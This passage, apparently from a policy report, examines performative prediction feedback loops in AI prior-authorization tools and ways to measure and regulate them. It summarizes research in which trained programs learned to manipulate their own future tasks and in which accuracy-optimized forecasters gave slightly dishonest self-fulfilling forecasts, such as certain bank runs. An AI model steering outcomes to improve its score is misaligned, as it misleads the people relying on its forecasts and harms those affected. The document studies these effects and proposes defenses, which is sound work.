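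Ordinary retraining fits each new model to decisions that reviewers have already made. It does not compare the decisions that different scores would lead to, so it does not optimize for that gain. A retrained model can make its own predictions come true, but only as a side effect.

Krueger and colleagues studied when a training method would start to exploit such gains. They say an incentive is present if some behavior would improve the model's performance, and hidden if training does not lead the model to learn that behavior. In their simplest test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round. The program can thus make its next task easier by accepting an extra squared error of at least 0.25 now.

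Programs trained in the ordinary way almost never did this. Many did when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A copy whose odd predictions had made its own task easier scored well and was duplicated. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made this behavior more likely. In a second test, programs using Q-learning, a common training method, sometimes learned to sacrifice immediate reward for later reward without population-based training, although the researchers had set them to consider only immediate reward.

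In a simulated news service, population-based training made recommendations accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and drove some types of reader away faster. Moving the programs between separate copies of their environment kept each from benefiting from its own influence. This largely solved the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

A vendor could create the same kind of selection unintentionally. Suppose it runs the stable scores in one region and the more extreme ones in another, then keeps whichever version has the lower error. It will choose the extreme scores, although neither version's training rewarded steering.

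### Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy

The incentive is more direct if a forecaster knows how people will respond and chooses the forecast that will earn the best score. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines this case, with a view to advanced AI systems that only answer questions. A proper scoring rule, such as squared error, gives an honest forecast the best expected score. This guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

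Their example is a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers respond to the forecast, and under the formula for how they respond, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the resulting probability of a run exactly. The table gives the average squared error of these three forecasts and of a forecast of 100%.

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance | Average squared error |
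|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A forecaster optimized only for this score would predict a bank run with certainty. That forecast would be slightly dishonest, and it would probably destroy a bank that would have had a 90% chance of surviving under a different, entirely accurate forecast.

If developers retrain the model by repeatedly replacing its forecast with the rate that forecast produced, a forecast that starts below 60% moves toward 10%, and one that starts above 60% moves toward 90%, which is a bank run. This happens regardless of which result scores better.

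A better scoring rule can solve only part of the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that under every strictly proper rule, the best-scoring forecast is sometimes inaccurate, even when exactly one accurate forecast exists. For yes-or-no questions, they can design rules that keep the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as desired, if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But these rules are impractical because they make accuracy far more important at some probabilities than at others. For questions with three or more possible answers, no proper rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

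The same incentive would push approval scores to extremes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models the probability of an outcome after a self-fulfilling forecast as a weighted average of the forecast and the original probability. The slow-correction example uses the same formula, with reviewers giving the score a weight of 0.8 and merit a weight of 0.2.

When merit is 70%, retraining settles at a score of 0.70, which has an average squared error of 0.21. A score of 1.0 would lead reviewers to approve 94% of requests and would reduce the error to 0.06. If stricter reviewers wanted to approve 45%, a score of zero would have the lowest error, and they would approve 9%. A system that maximized accuracy would therefore lead reviewers to approve almost everything or almost nothing, depending on whether they initially wanted to approve more or less than half of requests.

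These results come from proofs and simulations, not from studies of insurers' software. At naviHealth, the 1% target gave case managers, not the model, an incentive to make the forecasts come true.

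## How to measure the loop and weaken it

An insurer's records show each request's score and the reviewer's decision, but they seldom show whether the score changed the decision. In the invented example, type B requests always score 0.50 and reviewers approve half of them. The reviewers may be copying the score, or they may never look at it. Both explanations fit the records, and more records would not help, because no type B request has ever had a different score.

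*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that if a model always gives the same score to requests with the same details, the resulting data alone cannot, in general, show how much of an outcome came from the score and how much from the details. The exceptions all require the insurer to store the score with the decision.

A cutoff can help measure how scores affect approvals. Requests that score 0.79 and 0.81 are nearly alike, so if the insurer automatically approves those at 0.80 or more, a jump in approvals between them is an effect of the cutoff. The estimate holds only near 0.80, and it fails if clinics rework their requests to score just above the cutoff. A model that is more complicated than what it predicts can also help. Suppose the need for an injection rises in a straight line with a patient's pain rating, but the model's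 scores bend sharply at a rating of 6. If approvals bend there too, the scores probably caused it, unless reviewers have their own reasons for treating 6 as a threshold.

Random variation in the scores is the most dependable source of evidence, because it needs neither a cutoff nor an assumption about straight lines.

### Comparing two periods

The weakest test compares approval rates before and after the insurer introduces the model. The difference includes the effect of every link in the loop and of everything else that changed in the meantime. The test would mislead in the earlier example of the new reviewers, because the approval rate for type B rose from 50% to 60% but would have reached 70% without the scores.

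In a silent period, the model scores every request, but nobody sees the scores or sorts by them. This measures foresight, or how well the model predicts decisions it has not influenced. It measures none of the links, because nobody acts on the predictions. With the new reviewers, the insurer would find that a silent score of 0.50 goes with an approval rate of 70%, and could correct the score before anyone relied on it. If the rate dropped to 60% once reviewers could see the scores, the insurer would naturally suspect the scores, but a policy change in the same month could have had the same effect.

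### Hiding scores at random

A better test hides the scores for a random share of requests during the same months, so that changes in policy or staff affect both groups alike. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports such a trial in a Colorado county, where child-protection teams decide which reported families to investigate. The teams could see risk scores for only some families. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months. Families who were reported again stayed in their original group. If the researchers had reassigned families at random with each new report, those with many reports would have been more likely to have a visible score at some point.

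When teams had the scores, they investigated about as many families but chose them differently, and the children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams investigated high-scoring children no more often than before, so they were not simply following the scores. Hospital records were essential to this finding because the score predicted whether the agency would place a child in foster care, which is the agency's own decision. A match between scores and later placements would therefore have been weak evidence about the children's safety.

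Comparing only overall decision rates can hide a recommendation's influence on individual cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis of the Dane County bail experiment, found that showing the judge a recommendation raised agreement with it from 69.9% to 75.5% of cases, with no significant gain in accuracy. Yet the judge required cash bail in about 25% of cases with or without the recommendation, because it made some decisions stricter and others more lenient.

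*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trial in Utah with 9,855 cases. When the tool recommended release without cash bail, judges released about 28% of defendants if they saw the recommendation and 20% if they did not. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews this literature and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Insurance reviewers may respond more strongly than judges, who do not work to targets like naviHealth's.

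An insurer that runs such a trial must also take the hidden group out of triage, because reviewers can guess the score if low-scoring requests still go into the pile for close examination. Even then, the trial measures only how reviewers respond. It misses deterrence because clinicians who have stopped asking send no requests to either group. The sham review trial in New York could have missed deterrence for the same reason. Measuring it requires the trial of predicted denials described earlier, which counts unsubmitted drafts. In that trial, the vendor should assign whole clinics to each group, because a clinician who has seen predictions for some patients will use what they learned when deciding whether to submit requests for others.

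### How many requests a test needs

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, calculate how many cases it takes to detect a prediction's influence. If a share a of requests succeeds under one prediction and a share b under another, each group needs about

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²].

The 3.84 is the usual significance threshold, which chance alone would exceed one time in 20. With exactly N cases per group, the test would detect a real effect only about half the time. Detecting it four times in five takes roughly twice as many cases.

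| Comparison | Approval rates | N per group | Per group, for a four-in-five chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type B score shown or hidden | 60% and 70% | 175 | 360 |
| Score displayed as 0.45 or 0.55, with β = 0.8 | 50% and 58% | 300 | 610 |
| A slight influence | 50% and 52% | 4,800 | 9,800 |

With 500 type B requests a year, the invented insurer could detect the ten-point effect in about a year and a half, but the two-point effect would take almost 40 years. Assigning whole clinics takes longer. If each clinic sends 20 requests, and requests from the same clinic have a correlation of 0.05, the test needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many requests.

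Displaying slightly altered scores gives a direct estimate of β. If scores 0.10 apart lead to approval rates 0.08 apart, the estimate is 0.8. Unlike the two-step estimate from successive models, this method compares requests from the same months, so a change in coverage policy does not distort it. The objection is that the insurer would deliberately lower some patients' scores. Raising some scores and lowering none would largely address this.

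Some effects are too small to detect without impractically large samples. Gower-Winter and Krempl tried their method on data from a fashion website that had placed recommended items at random. An item's position affected clicks in the men's data, but the method detected this in only about half of the samples of 100,000. The method can also miss an influence that raises approvals for some patients and lowers them for others, as the bail recommendation in Dane County moved decisions in different directions for different defendants.

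### What an automatic alarm can detect

Companies often run software that monitors incoming data and raises an alarm when something changes. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) tested two common alarms on simulated feedback loops in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*. One monitors for rising errors, and it never went off, because a self-fulfilling loop can lower the error rate. The other monitors the incoming cases, and it often detected a change but could not show whether the model or something else had caused it.

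One way to detect the loop is to temporarily replace the model's predictions with a fixed pattern. A vendor might predict approval for every patient with a pain rating above 5 and denial for everyone else, then swap the two every 1,000 requests. If clinics send more requests of whichever kind is currently predicted to be approved, the predictions are influencing which requests they send. A trial with reviewers doesn't test this effect.

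The detector worked well in most of the simulations, with false alarms in up to 20% of runs that had no feedback. It failed when one outcome was very rare. It also works poorly once a loop has settled, because the mix of cases has stopped changing. Each run used 100,000 cases, and the invented insurer would take a century to receive that many injection requests. A large insurer would have enough requests, but clinicians may take months to change their habits. During those months, the vendor would be issuing predictions it knew to be wrong. Gower-Winter and colleagues found no real data with a known feedback loop to test the detector on.

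### Re-reviewing decisions blind

To check whether the decisions were right, and not only whether the score influenced them, an insurer can give a random sample of past requests to independent clinicians who see the file as it stood at the time, but not the score or the decision. The sample should include approvals, because reviewers can also approve requests wrongly, and clinicians who know that every file was refused may go looking for mistakes.

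Suppose the clinicians re-review 25 of the 250 type B denials and judge 40% of those requests appropriate. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 25), or about 19 percentage points, so about 50 to 150 of the denials could be wrongful. With 100 cases, the margin is about 10 points and the range narrows to about 75 to 125. The exact margins are a little smaller because the sample comes from only 250 denials. At an assumed $300 per case, the larger sample would cost $30,000.

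The clinicians' errors matter more when wrongful denials are rare. If the true rate were 13%, the share federal inspectors found when they checked 2019 denials, clinicians who misjudged one case in ten in either direction would report about 20%. Having two clinicians judge each file separately would reduce this problem but double the cost.

Re-review measures how far decisions depart from the merits of the requests, whatever the cause. Combining it with hiding the score from reviewers at random also shows whether the score is a cause. If clinicians disagreed with 30% of the decisions that reviewers made with the score and 20% of those they made without it, the score made the decisions worse. Neither method finds patients whose clinicians never made a request.

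### Approving some requests at random

Random approval also measures how refusal affects patients. Suppose the insurer approves 50 of the 250 type B requests it would otherwise refuse, chosen by lottery, and asks all 250 patients about their pain and mobility six months later. If the approved and refused patients differ by more than chance would explain, the approvals must have caused the difference. The comparison helps to show whether the refused patients needed the injection, but it does not measure how reviewers respond to a score. The insurer must also keep the lottery's approvals out of the training data, or it will train the next model on them as if they were reviewers' judgments.

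At $1,000 per injection, the 50 approvals would cost $50,000. If 40% of them were appropriate, the insurer should have been paying $20,000 of that anyway.

A lottery would give patients with equally good claims different answers by chance. But no patient would do worse than under the ordinary process, as long as the insurer uses the lottery only to approve requests. Random refusals would be indefensible, since they would deny people care that their policy promises. Answers to equal claims already vary with how well staffed the patient's clinic is, and a lottery does not favor the better-staffed clinics. These arguments for a lottery are weaker when a treatment is risky, or when other members' premiums pay for care that turns out to be useless. An insurer could limit both problems by including only borderline requests for treatments with a good safety record.

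The legal position is less clear. Public programs generally pay only for care that meets their coverage rules, which is another reason to restrict a lottery to borderline cases, and an insurer would be wise to get its regulator's agreement first. Lending offers a partial precedent. The South African lender studied by Karlan and Zinman set interest rates at random in 2003, and Monedo later approved loans at random, although Mendler-Dünner and colleagues write that regulation currently prevents anyone from observing the effects of random interest rates. *Hiring as Exploration* applies a related idea to interviews.

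### Better labels for the next model

Independent judgments can train a model as well as test it. Take the strict reviewers described earlier, who want to approve 45% of requests when merit is 70%, and who give the score a weight of 0.8. Retraining on their decisions settles at 0.45. Now suppose independent clinicians who never see the score judge a random 10% of requests, and developers use those labels in place of the reviewers' decisions. The next score is

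h′ = 0.9 × (0.09 + 0.8h) + 0.1 × 0.70,

which settles at 0.54. With independent labels for a quarter of the requests, it settles at 0.61. Developers who trained only on the independent labels would get a score near 0.70 straight away, but 50 labels per type leave a margin of error of about 13 points.

At a score of 0.70, the strict reviewers would approve 65% of requests instead of 45%. The remedy works because these reviewers follow the score. If they ignored it, better labels would improve the model without changing the decisions. An insurer might object that outside clinicians would be more generous than its policy allows. The clinicians could apply the insurer's own written criteria, which would make any disagreement with its reviewers easier to interpret.

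Successful appeals are a cheaper source of corrected labels because insurers already have them. Kannry, Koski and Toscos (2026), in *AI Use in Prior Authorization*, a paper for a medical informatics policy meeting, recommend using appeal results to improve AI tools. They report that patients appeal 11.5% of Medicare Advantage denials and that insurers approve about 80% of the appealed requests. Those rates are close to the ones in the earlier example, where reversals raised the recorded approval rate for type B only to 54%. If developers assumed that all denials would be reversed at the same rate as the appealed ones, they would raise it to 90%. The independent clinicians' figure of 70% lies between the two, and developers could not work it out from the appeals alone.

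Mello and colleagues also point out that a tool that predicts which appeals will succeed relies on the insurer's past behavior, so an insurer that rarely reverses its denials can make future appeals look pointless. The independent reviews of upheld Medicare Advantage denials would provide labels from outside the insurer, but only for patients who had appealed.

An insurer can also have reviewers permanently decide a random 10% of requests without the model. In the slow-correction example, where reviewers judge merit correctly but are swayed by the score, their unaided decisions would show a 70% approval rate for type B in the first year. Ordinary retraining takes 14 rounds to get within a percentage point of that. The strict reviewers' unaided decisions would show 45%, so this remedy removes the model's influence from the labels but not the institution's strictness. The main drawback is that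 some type A patients lose instant approval. At $50 per review, examining 50 type A requests by hand would cost the insurer only $2,500 a year.

### Automatic approval only

Mello and colleagues recommend that insurers attest that they use AI only for straightforward approvals. A medical professional would assess the more complex requests without an AI-prepared summary, because such a summary could give the reviewer a preconceived idea of the right answer. This would weaken the link from the score to the refusal. But if a summary saves six to ten minutes per request, as UnitedHealthcare's evidence-finding tool did, reviewing 500 type B requests without one would take 50 to 83 more hours.

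Reviewers would still know that every request they saw had failed to qualify for automatic approval. To weaken that signal, the insurer could add an unmarked random sample of requests that did qualify. Reviewers' decisions on that sample would also provide human labels for type A.

### Counting the requests that never arrive

An insurer can look for unfiled requests in its claims data. It would count the members with a diagnosis that often leads to an injection, then calculate how many injection requests it receives per 1,000 of them. A fall in that number could be a sign of deterrence, even if the approval rate was rising. To track withdrawn requests, the insurer only needs to keep each file and record the date of withdrawal.

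The counts are easy to collect, but they can have more than one explanation. Clinicians may have switched to a better treatment, or stopped asking for injections that patients did not need. Comparing the counts with the same clinics' requests to other insurers would help, since a change in medical practice should affect those requests too. Alpert and Sun used plans without a restriction as a comparison group. An insurer may not have its competitors' data, so a regulator is in a better position to make the comparison.

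### What the rules reach

California enacted SB 1120, a law on AI in utilization review, in September 2024. According to AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 1120* (2024), the law prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other competent professional may make that decision, after considering the patient's history and circumstances. Existing law already assigned these decisions to licensed professionals, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

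SB 1120 prevents a low score from automatically causing a refusal, but it does not stop reviewers from seeing the score, which can still influence their judgment. The ban on delay might cover triage that leaves low-scoring requests at the back of the queue, though the text does not mention sorting. The law does not address clinicians who stop making requests or developers who train a model on past denials.

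The law also requires insurers to review their tools periodically and revise them "to maximize accuracy and reliability", without defining accuracy. An insurer that measured accuracy against its own decisions could argue that retraining on those decisions satisfies the requirement. Perdomo showed that forecasts can be accurate even when they strongly influence events, so an accuracy rule cannot test for feedback. The clause that opens the tools to state inspection is more useful, because inspectors could ask for stored scores, the results of hidden-score trials and a blind re-review of denials.

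PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026) reports that other state legislatures are also going beyond broad AI laws to regulate coverage decisions specifically. These laws may do little for people in Medicare Advantage, because federal Medicare law can override state law, as it did for most of the claims in the nH Predict lawsuit. Federal rules set some standards for AI in Medicare Advantage, but according to Mello and colleagues, they do not require plans to have a process for ensuring compliance.

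Medicare Advantage insurers also have to publish approval and appeal figures. This may change an insurer's behavior by letting outsiders compare it with others, though it does not act directly on any link in the loop. An insurer may also respond by requiring permission for more routine services, which raises its approval rate without helping anyone. The figures leave out unfiled requests and do not show whether a denial was correct. Mello and colleagues want regulators to require insurers to disclose which AI tools they used, how they applied them and what resulted. Adding requests per 1,000 patients with a given diagnosis would show when people are deterred from filing, and publishing the results of blind re-reviews would let outsiders estimate wrongful denials without relying on who appeals.

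President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reports that the order hit California hardest, because the state had enacted more AI regulations than any other since 2016. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) points to AI legislation in Congress as an area to watch. A year after the order, Horowitz's *States are writing their own playbook* (2026) describes states still setting their own rules for AI in health care while federal rules remain unclear.

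If Congress or the courts overrode SB 1120, California would lose its explicit ban on refusals by software and its right under that law to inspect the tools. The older requirement that a licensed professional make the decision might survive, since it applies whether or not an insurer uses AI.
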